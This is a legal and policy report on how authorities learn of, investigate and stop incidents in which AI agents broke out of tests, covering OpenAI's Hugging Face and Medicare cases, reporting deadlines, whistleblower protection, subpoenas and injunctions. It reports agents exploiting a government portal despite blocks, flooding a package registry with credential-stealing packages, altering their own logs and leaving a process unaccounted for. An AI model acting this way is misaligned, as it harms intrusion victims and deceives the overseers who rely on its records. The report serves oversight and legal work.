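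OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. That weakens the law firm Trowers & Hamlins' claim that the company was not legally required to disclose it, though a company may also report out of caution. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the Ruby programming language's package registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about a break-in at an Australian government website. OpenAI's reporting so far looks too selective to show that the duty to report works.

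Reporting carries little legal risk in itself. Under the Commission's template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act also allows EU regulators to share information with US regulators, so a report filed in the EU could reach the US government before any US law required one.

A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on this duty counts an infringement of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. That guidance does not apply to Article 55, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes, so a model's developer cannot simply adopt its narrow reading.

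### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on the country's public health insurance. The site repeatedly blocked its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

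OpenAI said that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. In Australian time, the main dates were:

- **19 June:** the agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States).
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, having found it in a review of past runs.
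- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff see the email in their daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms the vulnerability, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.
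- **24 September:** the government tells the public.

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. At first OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring, but it then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

Nine more days then passed within the government before the news reached the prime minister's office. Services Australia had marked the incident as low impact, and the deputy prime minister later called its effect "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That was a reasonable measure of the damage. But the agency was treating the event as a fault in an old website, and its security chief had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute when a minister's adviser asked about it on 19 September. An intrusion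 by an unreleased model also raises questions about the model itself, and an agency repairing a website has no particular reason to ask them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports him saying the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI had since told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

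That improvement depends on company policy. Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to report such an event, and its critical-infrastructure law puts duties on infrastructure operators. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions" and would support mandatory disclosure.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell the government about an incident when the company stays silent or decides that the event does not fit a legal definition. In the Hugging Face case, on-call staff identified the agents' message board more than three weeks before OpenAI told the public anything.

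SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from taking certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

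A violation of SB 53 is a more useful ground for a report than a catastrophic danger, because a single intrusion that does $3 million of damage may not look like one. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, so an engineer who sees managers ignore that framework can go to the attorney general even if the incident itself was not reportable.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

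The protection still has gaps. The list of outside recipients leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, although that office runs the portal for incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the companies that test models for developers get no protection from retaliation. This omission is serious because an outside firm ran the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped. Employees outside the covered group must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a violation of law.

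The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group, including contractors, trainees and people who work for suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied it to reports of violations of the Act. A person who reasonably believes the information is true can report to an authority without first telling the company, and can go public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but European law probably would not stop a Californian employer from firing them.

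A whistleblower is most valuable when the company's records are unreliable. Before an authority formally demands documents, someone on the monitoring team can tell it that an agent altered a log and which other records to compare the log with.

### Deadlines in the invented case

Suppose the Monday is 7 December 2026. The developer discovers the agent's conduct at 09:00 and tells the parcel company at 15:00. All times are Pacific Time.

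| Duty | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer** | | |
| SB 53, incident report | Monday 09:00, if the altered log shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Tuesday 22 December |
| SB 53, 24-hour report | Never, because nobody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| SB 53, summary of internal risk | The incident starts no clock | The next regular summary, perhaps three months away |
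| New York and Illinois laws | Never, because neither law is yet in force | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Monday 09:00, if the Act covers the model | Saturday 12 December for a serious cybersecurity breach, if the developer signed the Code; otherwise without undue delay |
| **The parcel company** | | |
| NIS2 | Monday 15:00, if Irish legislation is in force and the incident is significant | Early warning by Tuesday 15:00, notification by Thursday 15:00, final report a month later |
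| GDPR | Monday 15:00, unless the breach is unlikely to put customers at risk | Thursday 10 December, 15:00 |
| SEC Form 8-K | When the company, if listed in the US, decides the incident is material | Friday 11 December, if it decides on Monday |
| CIRCIA | Monday 15:00, if the final rule is in force and covers the company | Thursday 10 December, 15:00 |
| Texas data-breach law | When the company determines that sensitive data about at least 250 Texans was taken | Wednesday 6 January 2027, if it determines this on Monday |
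| Australian and Chinese laws | Never, because the facts involve neither country | None |

The developer has a good reason to file a report under SB 53. Its agent altered a log that supervisors relied on, and did this during ordinary research rather than a test of deception. It also broke into another company's systems, and one process is still missing. The developer could argue that none of this makes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage more likely, and the state would then have to show that it does. If the missing process turned up inside a hospital's systems, the duty to report within 24 hours could begin at once.

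In Europe, the Commission could argue that copying the customer records infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, an argument the Hugging Face facts did not support. The Code allows 15 days to report such an infringement, so the deadline would be 22 December. The developer would still dispute that the AI Act or the GDPR applies to it.

The parcel company had the firmest reporting deadlines, but they all depended on the developer's call at 15:00 or on the company detecting the break-in itself. The agent had been active for nine days by then. Without the call or that detection, no victim's deadline would have started.

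The first mandatory report is likely to reach Ireland's cybersecurity authority on Tuesday or its data-protection authority by Thursday, and it will describe stolen customer records. The parcel company cannot report the altered log or the missing process unless the developer has told it about them. A member of the developer's monitoring team could report both to California's attorney general on Monday afternoon, and would be most clearly protected if the developer was also breaking its own safety framework.

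## Getting the facts from the company

The first report of an incident usually describes the harm to the victim. To decide whether to stop the system, an authority also needs access to the agent's logs, the people who configured it and often the model itself, all of which the developer controls. Asking is faster than most legal demands, but it lets the developer choose what to hand over. Legal demands remove much of that choice, and can take anywhere from a few hours to most of a year.

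### Voluntary access

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute that tests frontier models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. Neither institute has statutory power to demand a model, a document or a witness.

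These agreements help in an emergency because the testers already know the developer's staff and can start as soon as the company invites them. But the agreements mainly cover models headed for release, so the testers may never have seen a research model that the developer uses only internally.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. At a meeting with officials on 3 December the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers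 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- **31 December 2026:** each company forms the internal team, hires the auditor and announces a process for making sure its models do not enter other systems in unexpected ways.
- **31 January 2027:** minimum standards for internal controls are in place. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

The Accord gives the government no right to see anything, since the auditor reports to the company's board. The Accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter note that a company that breaks its public commitments could face a deceptive-practices claim or, if listed, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that nobody has said which agency judges compliance or what counts as a failure.

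Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches early. The first meeting did not discuss any new rules.

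Scott Kupor, another of the leaders, said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Force has some indirect leverage. One of its members, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to produce documents. According to the Cato Institute, Michael has also said that the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that does not cooperate. The institute regards this as coercion without published criteria or a route of appeal. A company under that threat may well answer quickly, but the threat could also invalidate its consent to a search, because American courts accept consent only if the company gave it freely.

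### Powers to compel

An authority that cannot wait for cooperation, or does not trust it, can use several forms of compulsory process. The times below are typical when the company does not fight the demand in court.

| Power | Who uses it | What it requires | Time to first results | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional subpoena | A committee of Congress | A legislative purpose | Weeks | Contempt proceedings or a civil suit |
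| FTC study under section 6(b) | The FTC | No suspected violation | About 45 days | The FTC asks a court to enforce the order |
| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC | An investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices | About 30 days | The FTC asks a court to enforce the demand |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The Commerce Department | A national-defence purpose, and an Act still in force | Weeks | Prosecution |
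| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The AI Office | A provider of a general-purpose model | Weeks | A fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office | An inadequate reply, or a systemic risk to investigate | No fixed time | A fine |
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutors | A possible federal crime | Days or weeks; at once in an emergency | Contempt of court |
| Search warrant | Federal agents, with a judge's approval | Probable cause | Hours | Agents enter and take the evidence |

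### Legislative inquiries

Members of Congress usually begin with a letter, which a company can ignore. In August 2026, House members asked OpenAI to provide its internal logs of the Hugging Face break-in by the 24th. OpenAI supplied some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright.

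On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked about every time the company's agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. He also complained that METR's reviewers had been unable to query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. He had to ask because he could not point to a law giving them that access.

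A committee can follow a letter with a subpoena, but enforcement is slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed documents from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. He refused to comply, the full Senate voted to sue him in March 2016, and a federal judge ordered him to produce the documents in August. Elections can also interrupt an inquiry. The Democrats' victory in November means Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, and his successor can drop the investigation or expand it.

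At the Australian hearing of 6 October, Jason Kwon of OpenAI explained why his staff had taken weeks to tell the government about the Medicare breach, which logs could not have shown. Hearings are a good way to establish who decided what and when, but a committee is poorly placed to examine a model. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, but they have little means of enforcing a summons against someone who stays abroad.

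### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business even when it suspects no violation. The agency used this power in January 2024 to study partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff published their report a year later. A study like this can show how an industry handles incidents, but it is no use during one.

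The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a civil investigative demand to require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. To issue one, it need only be investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices. The recipient can petition the agency to withdraw or narrow the demand, normally within 20 days. If the petition fails and the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, because it cannot fine the company for refusing.

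The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. Citing an unnamed source quoted by Axios, Engadget adds that the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to other companies. These demands require testimony to the FTC's own investigators, not before Congress as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests.

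The request for marketing materials reflects the FTC's power to allege deception if a company told customers that its safeguards would contain its agents and they did not. A model used only inside the company may have no marketing. The FTC would then have to investigate unfairness, which requires substantial injury to consumers, such as the exposure of their personal data.

### The Defense Production Act

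Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The power covers sworn testimony and the inspection of premises as well as documents. The president has delegated it to the Commerce Department, but the department's export-control bureau has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence.

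President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the department to use this power to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs, their security for model weights and the results of adversarial tests. Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether a law about production could authorize this. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds their arguments legally dubious, but concedes that continuing reports were unusual because the power had been used for one-off surveys. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question.

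A targeted demand about one dangerous incident would be easier to defend than a permanent reporting system. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a demand about an agent that had entered a power company's network would fit well. A demand about an agent in a parcel company's customer database would be harder to defend.

The subpoena power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act may have expired. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, and section 705 is one of the provisions that expire unless Congress extends them. An official should confirm that a later extension covers the date of the demand, because the company could easily refuse a subpoena issued under an expired provision.

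### The EU's AI Office and other foreign regulators

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to produce documents and any further information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the reply is inadequate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model through an online interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Article 92 does not mention entering the company's premises.

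The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The safety requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

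The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the break-ins, asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that her office had sent the questions on a Friday (it must have been 6 November). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). That was four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

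Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources dated the Commission's questions to October rather than November. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, so it had not yet used Article 92 against either company.

The companies could dispute whether these powers extend to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. That policy is sensible, but it has little support in the Act's text, which doesn't mention models escaping from testing. The dispute may not matter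 much for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both sell other models in Europe and the Commission can ask how they manage those models' risks. A developer that had never released a model would have a much better argument for not answering.

Data-protection regulators can act sooner if personal data is involved. Under the GDPR, an authority can order a company that handles the data to provide information and give access to its premises and equipment. The UK's regulator can require a company to provide information within 24 hours if it explains why the matter is urgent. In China, Article 19 of the generative AI measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical support. Even a developer not covered by those measures must cooperate under China's Data Security Law when the police or security services need data for an investigation.

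### Grand juries and search warrants

A grand jury is a group of citizens that investigates possible federal crimes under the direction of prosecutors. The prosecutors can subpoena documents and witnesses in its name without showing probable cause (a reasonable basis for believing a crime has occurred). Companies cannot refuse on the ground of self-incrimination, although individual employees can decline to answer questions that might incriminate them. Most subpoenas allow days or weeks to comply. A "forthwith" subpoena requires immediate delivery, and Justice Department policy reserves it for cases that justify the urgency.

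The main drawback of using a grand jury is secrecy. Prosecutors can share grand jury material with government experts who help them enforce criminal law, but they generally need a court order to give it to a civil regulator. The FTC or a state attorney general may therefore have to demand the same documents from the company separately.

A search warrant is the fastest way to get evidence from an unwilling company. An FBI agent swears to the facts, a magistrate judge can approve the warrant by telephone, and agents can begin the search the same day. Agents need probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is on the company's premises, but the company itself need not be a suspect.

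Getting a warrant is unusually difficult in an AI incident, because there may have been no crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if no person intended the break-in. In the first hours, investigators cannot rule out that an employee directed the agent or that an outsider took control of it, and a judge could find probable cause on that basis. The sworn statement supporting the warrant must be candid about what investigators know, including the developer's claim that the agent acted alone. The case for a warrant gets weaker as the evidence for that claim gets stronger.

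A warrant must also name the places agents will search and describe what they can take. A developer may spread its computers over data centres in several states, but a magistrate can usually authorise a search only within the local district. Agents who enter a data centre may need the company's engineers to find the right machines and provide passwords. Courts can order third parties to help with a search, but the limits of that power are unsettled. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone, and the government dropped the case after it found another way to unlock it.

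The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November 2026 to coordinate its civil and criminal work on AI. The memo that created it allows the task force to ask prosecutors to notify it before they open investigations, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Advance notice could prevent two offices from issuing conflicting demands to the same developer. It could also delay the first office to act if prosecutors ended up having to wait for the task force's approval.

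### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a company that refused to admit them, even though a statute allowed the inspection. A statute that authorises inspections, such as section 705, does not remove that requirement.

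The Court has made the warrant requirement easier to meet for routine inspections. Inspectors don't need evidence of a particular violation to get an administrative warrant if they show that they chose the business under a reasonable, neutral plan. If the government demands records, the company must usually have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, as the Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel registers.

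Government agents can enter without any warrant if they have consent. They can also do so in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing and mining. The Court refused to add hotels to those industries in *Patel*, and frontier AI development is a much weaker candidate than hotels because it has no federal licensing system.

The remaining exception is for emergencies in which waiting for a judge would endanger people or allow someone to destroy evidence. Firefighters can enter a burning building, for example, and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. If an agent were interfering with a hospital's systems and the developer refused to act, officers would have a strong argument for entering to stop it. If a judge were available by telephone, they would also have to explain why they could not wait an hour for a warrant. Once the danger had passed,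 they would need a warrant to stay and search the company's records.

### Preserving the evidence

An investigator may need four kinds of evidence from the developer, and they last for different lengths of time. The weights show which version of the model was running, but a training run may soon replace that version. Logs show the agent's commands and the replies, although many companies delete logs automatically after a fixed period. Staff messages and access records show who knew what. The most fragile evidence is the agent's working state, which includes the text it is processing, its temporary files, and the passwords and keys in the computer's memory. Most of this disappears when somebody ends the process.

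Stopping an agent immediately can destroy the best evidence of what it was about to do and where it had sent copies or instructions. Leaving it running for investigators may let it do more harm or alter more records. A reasonable compromise is to cut the machine's network connections, pause it, copy its memory and disks, and then stop the agent. On a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers can freeze and copy as a file, this may take minutes. If engineers cannot isolate the agent quickly, they should stop it and accept the loss of evidence, because investigators can partly reconstruct its past actions from other records.

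An agent can tamper with its own log, as some of the Hugging Face agents did. Network equipment, the cloud provider and the victim's servers keep separate records that the agent may not have been able to change. Investigators should copy these records first and compare the developer's logs with them.

Preserved weights let independent testers put the model back into a similar situation, which Hawley complained that METR's reviewers could not do. Testers have to repeat a scenario many times because a model's output varies between runs. Even then, the result is only an approximation if the websites and files the agent used have changed. Keeping the weights also keeps a dangerous model in existence. The safest arrangement is to store an encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection and record the file's digital fingerprint, so that anyone can later confirm that the file hasn't changed.

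A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a federal court can penalise it for losing electronic records. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A letter asking a developer to preserve evidence usually creates no new duty, but it makes later deletion very hard to explain as an accident. Under federal law, investigators can require communication and cloud providers, including one that rents computers to the developer, to keep relevant records for 90 days, and they can renew the demand once.

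### The first 72 hours of the invented case

Suppose the parcel company calls the FBI at 16:00 on Monday 7 December, an hour after it hears from the developer. Seventy-two hours after the developer's discovery is 09:00 on Thursday. The best approach is to start with cooperation, add a narrow legal demand the next morning, and keep a warrant ready.

- **Monday, 16:00 to 18:00:** FBI agents get the parcel company's consent to copy the logs on its Texas servers. They telephone the developer's lawyers and ask the company to isolate affected machines before wiping or restarting anything. A letter follows with a list of what to keep: the weights, both versions of the altered log, network records, staff messages and the memory of any machine where the missing process may be.
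- **Monday evening:** The FBI sends a preservation demand to the developer's cloud provider, if it has one. It asks the developer to accept technical help from CAISI and to agree in writing that the FBI can share what it receives with California, the FTC and the Irish authorities. Prosecutors start to draft a warrant application.
- **Tuesday, 09:00:** Prosecutors serve a forthwith grand jury subpoena for the few records that would help to find the missing process, such as the agent's credentials, its account permissions and its outgoing connections.
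- **Tuesday afternoon:** Investigators compare the developer's logs with those from Texas. If the developer refuses to produce records, staff delete something, or the two sets conflict in a way the company cannot explain, prosecutors go to a magistrate that evening.
- **Wednesday:** Agents interview the engineers who found the problem and those who configured the agent. CAISI's testers begin to question an isolated copy of the model, if the developer agrees.
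- **Thursday, 09:00:** Investigators report to whichever authority is deciding whether to seek an order to stop the system. They say whether the missing process is still running and how far they trust the developer's account.

Searching the developer immediately, on Monday night, would occupy the engineers who are looking for the missing process and are the most likely to find it. Waiting a day does give the developer time to tamper with its records, but it has stopped what it could find and told the victim within six hours, which a company hiding an intrusion would be unlikely to do. If investigators have misjudged the company, they can use the copies from Texas and the cloud provider to detect tampering.

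Starting with consent also lets investigators share material much more freely than if they had obtained it through a grand jury. Under the written agreement, the FBI could send the relevant logs to Ireland's data-protection authority, which may have no power to get them directly from the developer.

Agencies can leave their slower powers until the missing process is no longer the main concern. If the FTC issued a demand on Thursday, it would probably receive the first documents in January. California's attorney general could use a state subpoena to find out whether the developer followed its own safety framework. The AI Office could send a request under Article 91, though the developer would dispute that the article applies.

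## Stopping the system in the United States through the courts

The quickest way to stop an AI system is to ask the company running it to switch it off. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs in July 2026 without an order. Three weeks earlier, however, its on-call staff had advised that the test did not need to stop, so the request should go to someone with authority to shut the system down. It should also specify what must stop, by when, and how the company will confirm that it has. The company has good reason to answer truthfully, because knowingly lying to federal officials about a material fact is a crime.

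A willing company can also agree to a court order. A judge can sign it the same day, and the government can then ask for contempt penalties if the company violates it.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons why an ordinary shutdown might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act or unable to, the agent may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A court order mainly solves the first problem. A judge can also settle a disagreement about the facts, but an injunction doesn't help engineers find a process they have lost track of. Colgan and colleagues still regard the courts as the realistic route when a company refuses to shut the system down.

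### CISA's emergency directives

The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, can't order a private company to shut down a system. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, issue an emergency directive "to the head of an agency". The directive can require any lawful action to protect that agency's information systems, including systems that a contractor runs on its behalf. It must use the least intrusive means and last for the shortest practicable time. The power doesn't cover military, intelligence or other national-security systems.

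In December 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down SolarWinds' Orion network software, which Russian hackers had tampered with. The order did not bind SolarWinds, and the company's private customers received only advice.

CISA could similarly order agencies to disconnect a commercial AI agent that behaves dangerously. If the agent runs on a model that its developer uses only internally, the agencies probably have nothing to disconnect, but CISA can still warn likely targets and offer the developer technical help.

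### Temporary restraining orders

A temporary restraining order is a short injunction that keeps things from getting worse until a judge can hold a proper hearing. In federal court the applicant files a complaint, a motion, sworn statements of the facts and a draft order. It must generally show four things:

- it will probably win the case;
- it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair if the judge does nothing;
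- that harm outweighs the burden on the other side;
- the order would serve the public interest.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the company if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the company could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing what they did to notify the company, or why notice should not be required. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the company agrees. A preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case, always requires notice and usually takes weeks to obtain.

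In an emergency, a judge may rule within hours of receiving the papers. Preparing them often takes longer, because someone has to swear to what the agent did, which company controls it and why the agent is likely to do more. If the company's lawyers are known, a reasonable estimate is one to three days from the decision to sue to the order. Notifying the lawyers by telephone takes little time and makes the order harder to challenge later.

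A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the company must or must not do. An order to stop running a named model on the company's own and rented machines would be much clearer than an order to "regain control of your AI", which would be too vague to enforce. Courts are also more cautious about orders that require a company to take new action, such as searching every server, than about orders to stop doing something. A company that cannot comply has a defence to civil contempt, so the order should require steps that its engineers can take.

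### Choosing a law to sue under

A judge cannot issue an injunction just because a system seems dangerous. The applicant needs a legal claim, and no federal law gives the government one written for escaped AI agents. SB 53 does not fill the gap, because it provides for civil penalties and not for an order to stop a model. These are the main alternatives:

| Legal basis | Who can ask | Conduct it covers | Whether someone must have intended the conduct |
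|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 13(b) | FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices that are happening or about to happen | No |
| Federal fraud injunction statute | US attorney general | Listed frauds and related offences that are happening or about to happen | Yes |
| Federal wiretapping injunction statute | US attorney general | Felony interception of communications that is happening or about to happen | Yes |
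| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, civil claim | A victim with enough damage or loss | Access to a computer without authorisation, among other things | Generally yes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general and some local prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business acts, including past ones | Usually no |
| Public nuisance in California | State attorney general and some local authorities | Substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | No, if the company was negligent |

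The most useful federal precedent comes from Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In June 2009 the FTC got a restraining order against Pricewert, an internet provider it accused of hosting criminal content and botnets (networks of infected computers controlled by one operator). The court also ordered the data centres and internet companies that served Pricewert to cut it off. Section 13(b) requires the judge to weigh the fairness to each side and the agency's chance of success, and does not list irreparable harm.

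Pricewert allegedly sought criminals as customers, whereas a developer whose agent escapes has usually just failed to contain it. The FTC would have to argue that this failure was an unfair practice and that consumers could not have avoided the injury. Courts have accepted similar arguments about companies that protected customer data badly. If the agent has already stopped, though, the FTC may struggle to show that a violation is happening or about to happen. A federal appeals court held in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that an old violation and a general chance of another were not enough. The FTC's commissioners must also vote to authorise the suit.

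### Whether an intrusion counts as fraud

The Justice Department has used the statutes that authorize injunctions against fraud and wiretapping together against botnets. In April 2011 it sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, malicious software that recorded passwords and had infected about two million computers. A federal court in Connecticut issued a restraining order that let the government replace the operators' servers with its own. Infected machines then contacted the new servers and received a command to stop running the program.

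Congress passed the fraud statute in 1984. Raspanti and Abay (2024) describe it as "relatively untapped yet formidable" and discuss its use to halt fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the government does not have to post a bond, and a judge can act at any point in the case to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury" to the people the suit is meant to protect.

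The problem is the statute's list of offences, which includes mail, wire and bank fraud, some false claims and false statements to the government, and banking and health-care offences, but not violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2015 the Obama administration asked Congress to allow injunctions against botnets used for crimes not on the list, but the U.S. Code's *Injunctions against fraud* still had the same list in May 2026.

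To use the statute against a developer, the government would therefore have to treat the intrusion as wire fraud. It could argue that the agent posed as an authorised user when it logged in with stolen credentials, and that the confidential records it took were property. Neither argument is absurd, and the Supreme Court has treated a newspaper's confidential information as property. But wire fraud requires a scheme and an intent to defraud, and the statute applies to a "person", which includes a company but almost certainly not an AI agent. The government would need to show that the developer's staff had that intent.

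If the company refuses to stop the agent after officials tell it about the stolen credentials, it can no longer say that it didn't know. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, says courts can also treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so a written notice is valuable even if the company ignores it. But knowing about an intrusion is closer to the intent required for hacking than to an intent to defraud, and no statute lets the Justice Department seek an injunction against hacking. The fraud statute would work against a company that profited from the stolen data or lied to the victim, but it is poorly suited to one that has honestly lost track of its agent.

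The wiretapping statute applies to even fewer cases. Coreflood captured what people typed as they sent it to their banks. Under most courts' reading of the law, an agent that copies a stored database has not intercepted a communication in transit. The government would have a better claim if the agent had installed a tool to collect passwords from network traffic, but it would still have to show that someone acted intentionally.

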